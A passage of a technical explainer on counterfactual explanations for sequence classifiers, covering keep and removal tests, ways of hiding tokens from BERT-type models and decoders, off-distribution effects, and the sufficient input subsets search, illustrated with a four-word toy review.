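# Counterfactual explanation from sub-sequences: what showing a model part of its input reveals about the features it relies on

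## What is tested when a model sees only part of an input?

A sequence classifier is a program that assigns an ordered list of elements to one of a fixed number of classes. The elements may be the words of a film review, the bases in a strand of DNA, the entries of an event log or the readings of a heart monitor. The classes may be "positive" and "negative", or "normal" and "at risk". Most such programs today are machine-learned models with so many parameters that nobody can tell from inspecting them why a given input received its label. An investigator can instead experiment on the input by hiding some of the elements, running the model on the rest, and recording whether the label stays the same. The investigator hopes to learn from a series of such runs which features of the input the model relies on.

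A model usually computes a score for the class of interest and assigns that class if the score passes a threshold. When there are several classes, it assigns the one with the highest score. The threshold depends as much on the people who run the system as on the model. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) mentions a lender that grants credit to someone with a fairly high estimated probability of default because the interest rate is also high. Hiding part of an input may change the score, but the change is a flip only if it also changes the predicted class.

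### The keep test and the removal test

A sub-sequence is what remains when some elements of a sequence are removed and the others are kept in order. It may have gaps, as "not great" does when taken from "not bad, great cast". A sub-sequence without gaps, such as "great cast", is a segment. For some data, only segments are worth testing. A single reading from an electrocardiogram means nothing by itself, and Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of explanation methods for time series, point out that often only certain patterns or contiguous stretches carry meaning, such as the stretch that contains an arrhythmia. Researchers can also choose the size of an element. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, mostly hide single words, but in one case study they hide whole sentences.

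In a keep test, the investigator shows the model only a chosen part of the input, hides the rest, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to text, DNA and images, and expresses it as an inequality. Let *x* be the input, *S* a set of positions in it, *x<sub>S</sub>* the input with everything outside *S* masked, *f* the model's score, and *τ* the threshold. The part *S* passes, and is called sufficient, when *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*) ≥ *τ*.

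In a removal test, the investigator hides the chosen part of the input and leaves the rest in place. If the prediction flips, the hidden part was necessary for it. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) uses this test to define an explanation of a document's class as a set of words whose removal changes the class, provided that removing only some of them would not. One of the paper's models sorted web pages into adult and non-adult content so that advertisers could avoid the adult ones. It gave one page a score of 1.048, where anything above 0 counts as adult. Removing the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" lowered the score to -0.008 and flipped the label. "Welcome" plausibly belongs on the list because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and has them confirm their age.

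A single run of the model can serve as both tests. Showing only "great" is the keep test for "great" and the removal test for all the other words together. The investigator looks for a small part to keep in the first test and a small part to remove in the second, and researchers disagree about which is better. Carter and colleagues object that a small part found by removal still depends heavily on the rest of the input, and that searches for such parts can turn up artifacts that are hard to interpret. A sufficient part doesn't depend on the rest of the input, but testing it means showing the model a mostly blank input, which is likely to be off-distribution, that is, unlike the inputs in the model's training data. Removing only a few words leaves something close to a normal document.

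### A counterfactual made of the original words

A counterfactual explanation of a model's label is a changed input that gets a different label. The usual example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. In the paper's general form, the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, an idea the paper describes with the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world". Such an explanation describes how the output depends on the facts in the input without describing the model's internal logic, so a bank can offer it without disclosing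 how its system works.

Anyone with access to the system can also check a counterfactual explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that causes are easier to establish here than in nature, because one can change the input and watch the output. The result applies only to the system. If a higher income reverses the bank's decision, it does not follow that low income makes people default.

The obvious way to change a text is to swap words. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) describes HotFlip, a method originally designed to attack classifiers. HotFlip uses the derivative of the classifier's output to rate possible substitutions at each position, and keeps substituting until the label changes or no positions are left. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (2020) explains the label of an event trace through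 edits that replace, insert or delete an event. When the changed input has to be a sub-sequence of the original, deletion is the only edit allowed, so every word in the changed input comes from the original, in the original order.

Allowing only deletions has several advantages. If swapping "great" for "awful" flips the label, the cause may be the absence of "great" or the presence of "awful", and the swap cannot separate the two effects. Deleting "great" adds no new word that could have caused the flip. Deletion also leaves far fewer changes to test. Martens and Provost's web-page model had a vocabulary of 73,730 words; with that vocabulary, a four-word text has 294,916 one-word substitutions but only four one-word deletions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same case using the term "absent evidence". They ask what the system would have decided without a given piece of information,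 which is a much narrower question than what it would have decided under any conceivable change.

Deletion cannot produce every counterfactual. For example, it cannot raise an applicant's income. It can also create a meaning that was not in the original input, even though it adds no words. Deleting "bad" from "not bad, great cast" leaves "not great cast", which reverses the reviewer's opinion. With most models, the investigator must also replace the hidden element with something, such as a blank, a mask symbol or an average value, and the replacement can itself affect the result.

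### The four-word review

A toy sentiment model makes the definitions concrete. Its input is the review "not bad, great cast", with any of the four words hidden. The score starts at -0.5. It goes down by 2 if "bad" is visible, up by 2 if "great" is visible, and up by 3 if "not" and "bad" are both visible. "Cast" adds nothing. Write *n*, *b* and *g* for "not", "bad" and "great", each equal to 1 when the word is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the rule is

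score = -0.5 - 2*b* + 2*g* + 3*nb*.

The label is positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. Because "cast" makes no difference, eight combinations cover every case.

| Visible | Hidden | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not, bad, great | -0.5 | negative |
| not | bad, great | -0.5 | negative |
| bad | not, great | -2.5 | negative |
| great | not, bad | 1.5 | positive |
| not, bad | great | 0.5 | positive |
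| not, great | bad | 1.5 | positive |
| bad, great | not | -0.5 | negative |
| not, bad, great | none | 2.5 | positive |

The model's output depends only on which words are present, whereas a real sequence classifier's output usually depends on their order too. Goethals and colleagues note that the first counterfactual method for text had the same limitation, because it treated a document as an unordered collection of words.

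The whole review scores 2.5. "Great" alone scores 1.5 and keeps the positive label, so it is a sufficient part. Hiding only "not" lowers the score to -0.5 and flips the label, so "not" is a necessary part. Hiding only "great" lowers the score by 2 points but leaves the label positive.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use cases like this to argue that feature weights don't show which changes would alter a decision. Many popular methods explain a prediction with such weights, which measure each feature's effect on the score. In the toy review, one could rank the words by the points lost when each is hidden from the full text: 3 for "not", 2 for "great", 1 for "bad". The ranking doesn't show that hiding "not" is enough to change the label while hiding "great" is not. In their own example, a loan is refused, and income and loan amount carry the largest weights. The applicant still doesn't know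 whether changing one of them would be enough, or both, or whether even both would fall short.

Whether a part of the input is sufficient also depends on the threshold. If the toy model's threshold is raised from 0 to 2, "great" alone no longer passes the keep test, and only "not", "bad" and "great" together do. Carter and colleagues use a threshold of 0.85 for beer reviews with a positive aroma prediction, so a part that produces only a mildly positive prediction does not count as sufficient.

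Some of the literature uses "sufficient" in a stronger sense. In *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022), a sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. "Great" does not meet that standard, since the label turns negative when "bad" is added. A part is robustly sufficient if it yields the original prediction whichever other elements are also visible, and a part can pass the keep test without meeting this condition. The paper's counterfactuals also differ from removals because they invert features instead of hiding them, so a change to a black-and-white image can add a mark as easily as erase one.

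### Lost evidence and contrary evidence

When every word is hidden, the toy model still predicts negative, at -0.5. A model's default class is the one it predicts when its whole input is hidden. Martens and Provost describe non-adult as the default label, which a page gets when nothing on it points to adult content. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think most data-driven decision systems have a default. For example, a bank's fraud detector takes no action on a card payment unless something about it suggests fraud.

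The model labels both the empty input and "bad" alone as negative, but the empty input scores -0.5 and "bad" scores -2.5. A label can therefore flip from positive to negative for two reasons. The evidence for "positive" may be gone, so the model falls back to its default class, or the visible words may be evidence for "negative", which would make the label negative whatever the default. The model also labels "cast" alone as negative, but it scores -0.5, the same as the empty input, so the word contributes nothing and the label is the default.

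Comparing a fragment with the empty input is enough in clear cases, but it fails when the fragment contains evidence for both labels. "Bad, great" scores -0.5, the same as the empty input, because the two words cancel each other out. Hiding more of the input reveals this. When "bad" is hidden as well, the label returns to positive, so "bad" must have been counting against it.

Martens and Provost sort default-class predictions similarly. A document may contain no evidence for either class ("not"), evidence only for the default class ("bad"), or evidence for both, with the default side stronger ("bad, great"). They found many of the last kind among their web pages. The model scored one page that human raters had labeled adult at -0.143, which made it non-adult. Removing "watch" and "bikini" raised the score to 0.003 and changed the prediction to adult. "Bikini" seems to have been evidence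 against the adult class, presumably because swimsuit sites in general do not count as adult content. The model had missed 46 adult pages in the test data, and for each one Martens and Provost found words whose removal would have corrected the label.

Default classes are also the reason these methods explain only some predictions. Martens and Provost aim to explain only non-default predictions, reasoning that a page often gets the default label just because it lacks all of the many word combinations that would have changed the prediction. The method of Carter and colleagues returns no sufficient part if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. This is sensible because the smallest part that keeps the label would then be the empty one, which explains nothing about the document.

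### Hiding as little as possible, or showing as little as possible

If showing a model only part of its input flipped the prediction, the result could have come from either of two searches. The first looks for the smallest removal that flips the label. In the four-word review "not bad, great cast", that means removing "not", which leaves "bad, great cast". Martens and Provost have this search in mind, and it fits the idea of a closest possible world because most of the input stays the same.

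The other search looks for the smallest visible part that gets a different class. For the four-word review, that is the empty input. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, call this a trivial explanation, because removing everything will flip any prediction that is not the default. Requiring at least one visible word helps little, since "not", "bad" and "cast" are each classified as negative alone, and only "bad" gets that label because of the word itself. To be informative, the search would have to require more than a different label, for instance a score clearly beyond that of the empty input.

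The same search becomes informative when the original prediction is the default class. The toy model labels "bad, great cast" negative, and the smallest visible part it labels positive is "great". The empty input doesn't qualify because it is also labeled negative. The search can also find nothing, as with "bad cast", because the model labels that review and every sub-sequence of it negative.

Even the search for a small removal can have more than one answer. Hiding "bad" and "great" together leaves "not cast", which scores -0.5, so the label flips. Hiding only one of the two leaves the review positive. The pair is therefore minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it flips the label, but it is not the smallest removal, because hiding "not" alone also flips the label. A larger removal can also fail where a smaller one succeeds. Hiding both "not" and "bad" leaves "great cast", which is positive.

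### The cost of trying everything

Because of that last oddity, a few sub-sequences are not enough to infer the results for the rest without some knowledge of how the model combines its evidence. Lacking that knowledge, we can be sure of finding every sufficient and every necessary part only by running the model on every sub-sequence. Each of *n* elements is either visible or hidden, so this takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs. The four-word review needs 16, or 8 if "cast" is ignored, as in the table. A 20-word review needs 1,048,576, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second. A fairly long review of 200 words needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, too many for any computer to finish.

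Testing the smallest removals first and stopping when one changes the model's prediction helps when a short explanation exists. A text of 200 distinct words has 200 one-word removals, 19,900 two-word removals and 1,313,400 three-word removals, which is manageable with a fast model. Martens and Provost consider this approach workable for search queries or Twitter posts but drop it for web pages, where many of the explanations they found had a dozen words or more. There are about 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose 20 words out of 200. Practical methods therefore follow the most promising candidates and may miss a shorter explanation.

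Using coarser elements, such as sentences instead of words, reduces the number of possible inputs much more than showing only segments. A text of 200 words has 20,100 non-empty segments. If it is divided into ten sentences, it has 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden sentences, few enough to test them all. But hiding whole sentences cannot reveal that the label depended on a single "not", and showing only segments never tests "not" and "great" without the "bad" between them.

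Even a complete table of scores for an input would leave it unclear which words the model relies on. We know all eight of the toy model's scores and even its formula, but it is still hard to say whether the model relies on "bad" when it labels "not bad, great cast" positive. Alone, "bad" is evidence for the negative label. Next to "not", it is favorable, and hiding it from the full review lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5, which leaves the label positive. If "great" is already hidden, however, hiding "bad" does flip the label. All of these comparisons are correct, so the answer depends on which ones should count. With a real model there is a further doubt, because a fragment like "not cast" resembles nothing in the training data, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model handles whole reviews.

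## How can part of a sequence be hidden from a model?

Some models have a natural way to represent a missing word. Martens and Provost's web-page classifier received a value for every word in its vocabulary, and any one page lacked nearly all of those words. Hiding "welcome" meant giving it the value it had on every page without that word. Models that process a text word by word, or a heart trace reading by reading, usually have no such value. They require an input at each position, so the investigator has to choose a replacement value for the hidden part, and the model processes it like any other input.

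### Deleting a word or blanking it out

Most of the text models discussed below are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. It also records each token's position. Each layer updates a token's representation with information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. An investigator can hide a word by changing the text, the embeddings or the attention weights.

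The simplest method is to delete the word, which shortens the text and moves every later word up. If deleting "bad" leaves "not great cast", the model may react to the new pair "not great" as much as to the loss of "bad".

Replacing the hidden tokens with a mask token preserves the sequence's length and the positions of the remaining tokens. BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that researchers often use for classification, are first trained on large amounts of text to predict the words behind mask tokens, so the token is not entirely new to them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that this early training usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas a keep test may mask nearly all of them. Fine-tuning, a second round of training on the task itself, normally involves no masks and probably makes the models forget what the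 token meant.

Another option is to replace the word's embedding with zeros. The model processes the zeros as another embedding rather than as a missing word, and no word in the training data had that embedding.

Transformers also have a built-in way to exclude tokens. When texts of different lengths go through the model together, the software pads the short ones with filler and sets the attention mask to 0 for the filler, so that the other tokens don't attend to it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use the same mask to hide words. Unlike deletion, this leaves the remaining words in their original positions. But attention weights have to sum to 1, so the share that would have gone to the hidden word goes to the others.

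Such a shift in attention can change the prediction by itself. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) hides words from Llama and Mistral language models by setting the words' embeddings to zero. To account for the shift, it runs the test in two ways. If the model recomputes its attention weights from the altered input, the result shows how it behaves without the word. If it keeps the weights it had for the full input, the output changes mainly because the word's content is missing.

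### Filling the gap with something ordinary

In numerical data, a hidden value is often replaced with the average. Carter and colleagues do the same with text by replacing words with an average embedding, although no actual word has that embedding. Even for numbers, the average can be a poor guess. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) removed values from tabular records, filled them in again and then computed counterfactuals. The counterfactuals worked for the true records more often when the replacement values came from similar records than when they were overall averages.

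A value drawn at random from the data is at least a real one. In a text, though, a random word can bring in evidence of its own, as any swap can. Averaging over many replacements reduces this risk. In the version that Hase and colleagues test, a language model proposes words for the gap, the classifier scores each completed text, and the final prediction gives more weight to likely completions:

*p*(label | visible words) = Σ *p*(label | completed text) × *p*(completed text | visible words),

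where the sum runs over the possible completions. Hase and colleagues approximate it with ten completions per input, and even so it took over ten times as long as their other methods.

Fluent completions can also restore the word being tested. In "not ___, great cast", "bad" is a likely guess, so some of the completed texts will contain it. The average then estimates what the classifier would predict if the word had to be guessed from its context. This is a reasonable thing to estimate, but it makes a predictable word look unimportant even if the classifier uses it heavily.

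### A flip depends on the replacement value

The toy model from the first section ignores word order, so deleting a word and masking it produce the same score. Suppose we add a rule that lowers the score by 4 when "not" stands directly before "great". The full review still scores 2.5, because "bad" separates the two words. Now suppose two investigators test the effect of removing "bad".

| Method | What the model receives | Score | Label |
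|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | not great cast | -2.5 | negative |
| mask symbol | not ___ great cast | 1.5 | positive |

If deleting "bad" flips a model's label but masking it does not, both results can be correct, because a flip depends on the replacement value as well as the model. The claim that "bad" is necessary is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the word. The default class also depends on the replacement, since a model may give one label to an empty text and another to a row of mask tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares explanation methods on six language models, accordingly advises comparing results only when the hiding method is identical.

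### Gaps in a time series

Deleting part of a time series is rarely possible because, according to *timeXplain* (2020), most models for such data accept neither series of varying length nor missing values. Its method instead replaces a slice of the series with the corresponding slice of a second, artificial series. Ideally, the new slice adds no structure of its own.

The simplest replacement for a hidden slice is a flat line, set to the average of all readings in the dataset. In the middle of a heart trace, this creates a sudden step at each end of the slice, and a model may have learned to treat flat stretches as a symptom. *timeXplain* also uses a local average, taken separately for each time step across all the series. This preserves a pattern that every series shows at the same moment, but if the heartbeats in different recordings don't line up, the average smears them into a shape that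 no heart produces.

Gaussian noise can replace either kind of average. In the local version, each time step gets a random draw from a bell curve fitted to the readings at that step, so every value is plausible for that step. But if the draws are independent, the sequence is implausible, because real readings depend on earlier ones. In a hypothetical ward, patients' temperatures at any given minute average 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, while each patient's own temperature barely changes from one minute to the next. Independent draws would make a patient's temperature jump by about 0.7 degrees a minute, the standard deviation of the difference between two draws. These jumps might well trigger an alarm from a model that has learned to detect instability.

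*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) keeps the dependence on time by replacing a hidden reading with a value built from neighboring readings in the same series, for instance with a blur that averages them. One variant uses only past readings, for forecasting problems where the future is unknown. A blur removes a spike effectively but leaves a slow trend almost intact, so it is a poor test of whether the model relies on the trend.

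Intuition about which replacement value is neutral can be wrong. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) masked 20% of the data and estimated how likely the altered series were under the distribution of the originals, where a score closer to 0 means a more natural series. On one of its two test problems, filling the masked data with average values scored -30.8, worse than filling it with zeros, which scored -25.2. Values from the paper's own method scored -23.3, and those from a rival method scored -22.5. The order was the same on the other problem.

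### Inputs that the model never learned to read

Nearly all of these methods can produce off-distribution inputs, which worries many researchers. The most concrete version of the worry, which Hase and colleagues trace to Hooker and others, is that when removing words makes a model do worse, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unusual input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing as it stands. For a single trained model, they argue, the cause is clear, since the investigator replaced some words and the prediction changed. A model for which the same input was normal would be a different model, with different training data.

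Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on inputs unlike the training data are "socially misaligned" (a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg), meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Someone who reads that "great" was important for a prediction expects to find out how the model has learned to treat "great" as evidence. But if the test input is unlike anything in the training data, the data did not determine how the model responds to it. The response then depends heavily on factors nobody wanted explained, such as the random starting values of the model's parameters, the order of the training examples and the designers' technical settings.

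Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary, one word at a time. To explain a label, an investigator masks the word and compares the model's scores before and after. Every word is therefore compared with the same number, the model's score for a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. Suppose two copies of this model, trained from different random seeds, both give "great" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but the first gives the lone mask 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. Masking "great" lowers the first copy's score by 0.1, but it lowers the second's by 0.7 and flips the label. "Great" will therefore seem to matter much more to the second copy, even though both may have learned the same thing about the word.

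How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who wants to know how a deployed system will handle redacted documents needs to see its actual response to blanks, including any accidental effects of the blanks themselves. The objection applies when someone uses that response as evidence about which words the model relies on in ordinary, complete texts.

### Which replacement disturbs a model least?

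Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding tokens: the attention mask, the mask token, deletion, zeroed embeddings and averaging over a language model's fill-ins. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, ten times each with different random starting points. The datasets were SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences and requires the model to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Some loss is inevitable because hiding tokens removes information, but every method hid the same tokens, so a difference between methods should reflect how strange the input had become to the model.

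Hiding tokens with the attention mask or replacing them with the mask token disturbed the models least. On SNLI, the better of these two methods beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa, and on SST-2 by up to 2.42 and 4.72. Zeroing the embeddings did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT on SST-2. Averaging over fill-ins, which keeps the text most natural, regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best method.

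However, the comparison was not quite fair to averaging. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues hid ten different random selections of tokens in each text and took a majority vote over the predictions. They used only one selection for averaging because it was so slow. Ten fragments together reveal more of a text than one does, so the vote may account for part of the gap between averaging and the other methods.

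The results also differ between BERT and RoBERTa, which is a problem for anyone who uses masking to compare models. Some researchers apply the same explanation method to two models, mask the words it ranks highest, and conclude that the model whose output changes more is more interpretable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns that such comparisons can mislead, because removing words makes the inputs less like normal text. The model whose output changes more may just be more sensitive to missing words.

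### Training the model on partly hidden inputs

If a model has never learned what a gap in its input means, it can be trained on inputs with gaps. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every example to each training batch, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens and leaving its label unchanged. A review with only "cast" visible may therefore have either label, so the model can at best learn how often reviews containing "cast" are positive. After this training, the model's output on a partly hidden input is its best guess from the visible words.

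They tested the effect with BERT on SNLI. They left out averaging because it would have made training too slow. Accuracy on partly hidden inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement value then made almost no difference. The main exception was a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and zeroed embeddings when 80% of the tokens were hidden. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest fall was from 58.81% to 57.35%, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly.

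The larger drawback of retraining a model on fragments is that it changes the model's parameters, so the new model may rely on different words. Training on fragments favors using several clues, since any one of them may be missing, so the new model might depend less on a single strong word than the old one did. This is a problem only if the old model stays in use, because the explanations then describe a similar model rather than the old one. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model.

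Madsen and colleagues have since extended the idea with "masked fine-tuning", which leaves half of each batch complete and masks anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. They tested it on two sizes of RoBERTa across 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger model sometimes failed to train properly, in up to three runs out of five.

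One check masks every token, so that only the length of the text remains. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which suggests that their response to a fully masked input was largely accidental. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline.

A search for explanations also produces fragments that random masking rarely would, so a model that handles random fragments well may still fail on these. Madsen and colleagues therefore masked the tokens that various explanation methods had ranked highest and compared the model's internal embeddings with those for randomly masked validation texts. The embeddings consistently showed no significant difference only after masked fine-tuning. This test can detect off-distribution inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution.

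### Correcting the scores instead

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) try a repair that takes less computation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It targets "missingness bias", a systematic drift in predictions towards certain classes when features are hidden. In their example, a model detects a tumor in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although the tumor is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class for partly hidden inputs and for complete ones.

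Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the model's class scores *z* with *Wz* + *b*. It fits *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction for a partly hidden input matches the original prediction for the complete input as often as possible. For a model with two classes, that means fitting six numbers. They tested MCal on medical images, medical tables and exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the questions and replacing hidden words with the string "UNKWORDS". They report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. Changing the replacement value helped only in some cases.

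These results are encouraging, but drift is a crude measure of the problem because some predictions ought to change when evidence disappears. If the words that mark a page as adult are hidden, Martens and Provost's classifier should fall back to non-adult, yet a comparison of class frequencies would count this as bias. MCal also works only from the class scores, so it cannot take into account which words are hidden. With two classes, it acts much like moving the threshold, which can correct a general lean towards "healthy" but cannot recover a distinction that the scores no longer contain. The corrected model, like a retrained one, is also not quite the model that the investigator set out to explain.

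### Hiding words from large language models

Most large language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. They aren't trained on masked text, and many have no mask token. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) instead used a random embedding as the mask for two small decoders, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M. They fine-tuned these and two BERT-type models on classification tasks, then measured how the models' confidence changed when only the words that people had marked as important remained. Masking the other words and deleting them gave similar scores. This suggests that the choice between the two methods matters less for models of this kind, although the methods could still change the predicted class for different texts.

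It matters a great deal for a decoder without such fine-tuning. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared the standard instruction-following version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with a version they had fine-tuned on film reviews. They hid the 10% to 50% of tokens in each review that an explanation method ranked as most important. They counted an altered review as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three explanation methods.

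| Replacement | Off-distribution, fine-tuned model | Off-distribution, instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| attention mask | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| new words from Pythia | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |

The mask token is one of the two best choices for BERT and RoBERTa but among the worst for the instruction-following decoder. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less able to distinguish normal language from odd text. A model that could no longer do so would produce the same low figures even if its labels for odd text were meaningless.

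In their own proposal, the last row of the table, a second language model rewrites the hidden words so that the text stays fluent and points towards another label. This keeps the input normal, but the prediction may flip because of the new words rather than the absence of the old ones. *Noiser* (2025) avoids odd inputs by adding noise to the embeddings that is small enough to preserve the prediction. A word then remains partly visible, so the method measures the model's sensitivity to the word, not the effect of removing it.

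Another candidate is the padding token, the filler used to lengthen short texts. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) evaluated explanation methods for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with zeroed embeddings, then repeated the evaluation with padding tokens. Its own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and for LLaMA and Qwen the ranking against rival methods was unchanged. The paper avoids tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because these can attract a lot of attention whatever the text contains. In Qwen, however, the padding token is also the end-of-text token, so this precaution doesn't fully work. Even when the ranking of methods is stable, the set of flips may not be, because two replacement values can produce the same ranking but different results about which words are necessary.

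Training decoders to accept gaps seems feasible. Madsen and colleagues note that Vafa and others applied a similar idea to decoders in 2021, but they expect full masking support to be harder for these models than for BERT-type models and leave it to future work. They also mention a method that needs no training, telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that a certain marker stands for redacted text. This explains the gap to the model, but the prediction may also depend on how the model interprets the notice, and a text with redactions may itself seem suspicious.

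## Which part is enough to keep the prediction?

Once an investigator has chosen a replacement value, a keep test takes one run of the model. But a text of 200 words has far too many parts to test them all, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to test. Carter and colleagues search for sufficient parts with a method they call sufficient input subsets (SIS). SIS uses only the model's scores, so it works on any classifier an investigator can run, even one whose parameters are secret.

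SIS returns a collection of sets of positions, *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S<sub>K</sub>*, with no position in more than one set. Ideally, the collection meets three criteria:

1. Each set passes the keep test: *f*(*x<sub>S<sub>k</sub></sub>*) ≥ *τ*.
2. No smaller set inside any *S<sub>k</sub>* passes it.
3. If *R* is everything outside the collection, *f*(*x<sub>R</sub>*) < *τ*.

The first criterion requires each set to be enough on its own to keep the prediction, the second excludes words the set doesn't need, and the third requires that hiding all the sets at once removes the prediction. Meeting all three exactly would require an exhaustive search, so SIS approximates them.

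### Hiding the least useful word first

The method consists of three routines. BackSelect hides the elements one at a time and records the order:

1. Start with an empty stack *R* and a set *S* of visible elements.
2. For each element *i* in *S*, run the model with *i* hidden as well.
3. Hide the element whose absence leaves the highest score, *i*\* = argmax<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*S*∖{*i*}</sub>), and put it on top of the stack.
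4. Repeat until nothing is visible, then return the stack.

FindSIS goes through the stack from the top, so it shows the elements again in reverse order:

1. Start with everything hidden.
2. While the score is below *τ*, take the top element off the stack and show it.
3. When the score reaches *τ*, return the visible elements.

SIScollection repeats the two routines:

1. Start with the whole input as *S*.
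2. Run BackSelect on *S* and FindSIS on the resulting stack to get the next set, *S<sub>k</sub>*.
3. Take *S<sub>k</sub>* out of *S*, so that its elements stay hidden from now on.
4. If what is left of *S* scores below *τ*, stop and return the sets. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The last step of the published pseudocode mistakenly returns only the sets up to *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, leaving out the last one found. The documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the method, has a worked example in which the code returns the last set too.

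Here is the first run of BackSelect on the four-word review, with a threshold of 0. Each row gives the scores that would result from hiding each remaining word.

| Visible | Hide "not" | Hide "bad" | Hide "great" | Hide "cast" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, great, cast | -0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | cast |
| not, bad, great | -0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | – | bad |
| not, great | 1.5 | – | -0.5 | – | not |
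| great | – | – | -0.5 | – | great |

FindSIS starts with "great", the word hidden last. It scores 1.5 by itself, so the first set is "great". SIScollection sets this word aside and checks the remaining words, "not bad cast". They still score 0.5, so the search continues. BackSelect now hides "cast", "bad" and "not", in that order. FindSIS shows "not", which scores -0.5, then adds "bad", which raises the score to 0.5, so the second set is "not" and "bad". Only "cast" remains, and it scores -0.5, so the search stops.

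The result is easy to understand as an explanation. The review contains two pieces of evidence for the positive label, "great" and "not bad", and either alone would have been enough to keep the prediction.

For an input of *p* elements, the first pass of BackSelect takes *p* + (*p* − 1) + … + 1 = *p*(*p* + 1)/2 runs of the model, so finding *k* sets takes on the order of *p*<sup>2</sup>*k* runs. The four-word review takes 10 runs for the first set and 6 for the second, which is no better than trying all 16 combinations. But a 200-word review takes only 20,100 runs for its first set, or about 20 seconds at a thousand runs a second. The runs within each step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, leaving on the order of *pk* successive steps.

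This is still too slow for photographs, which have tens of thousands of pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster version that uses the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of hiding each element, then hides a batch at once. With batches of *b* elements, it needs about *p*/*b* gradient calculations per set. The sets still pass the keep test, but they may be larger than those from the original search.

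### Why the search goes backward, and all the way

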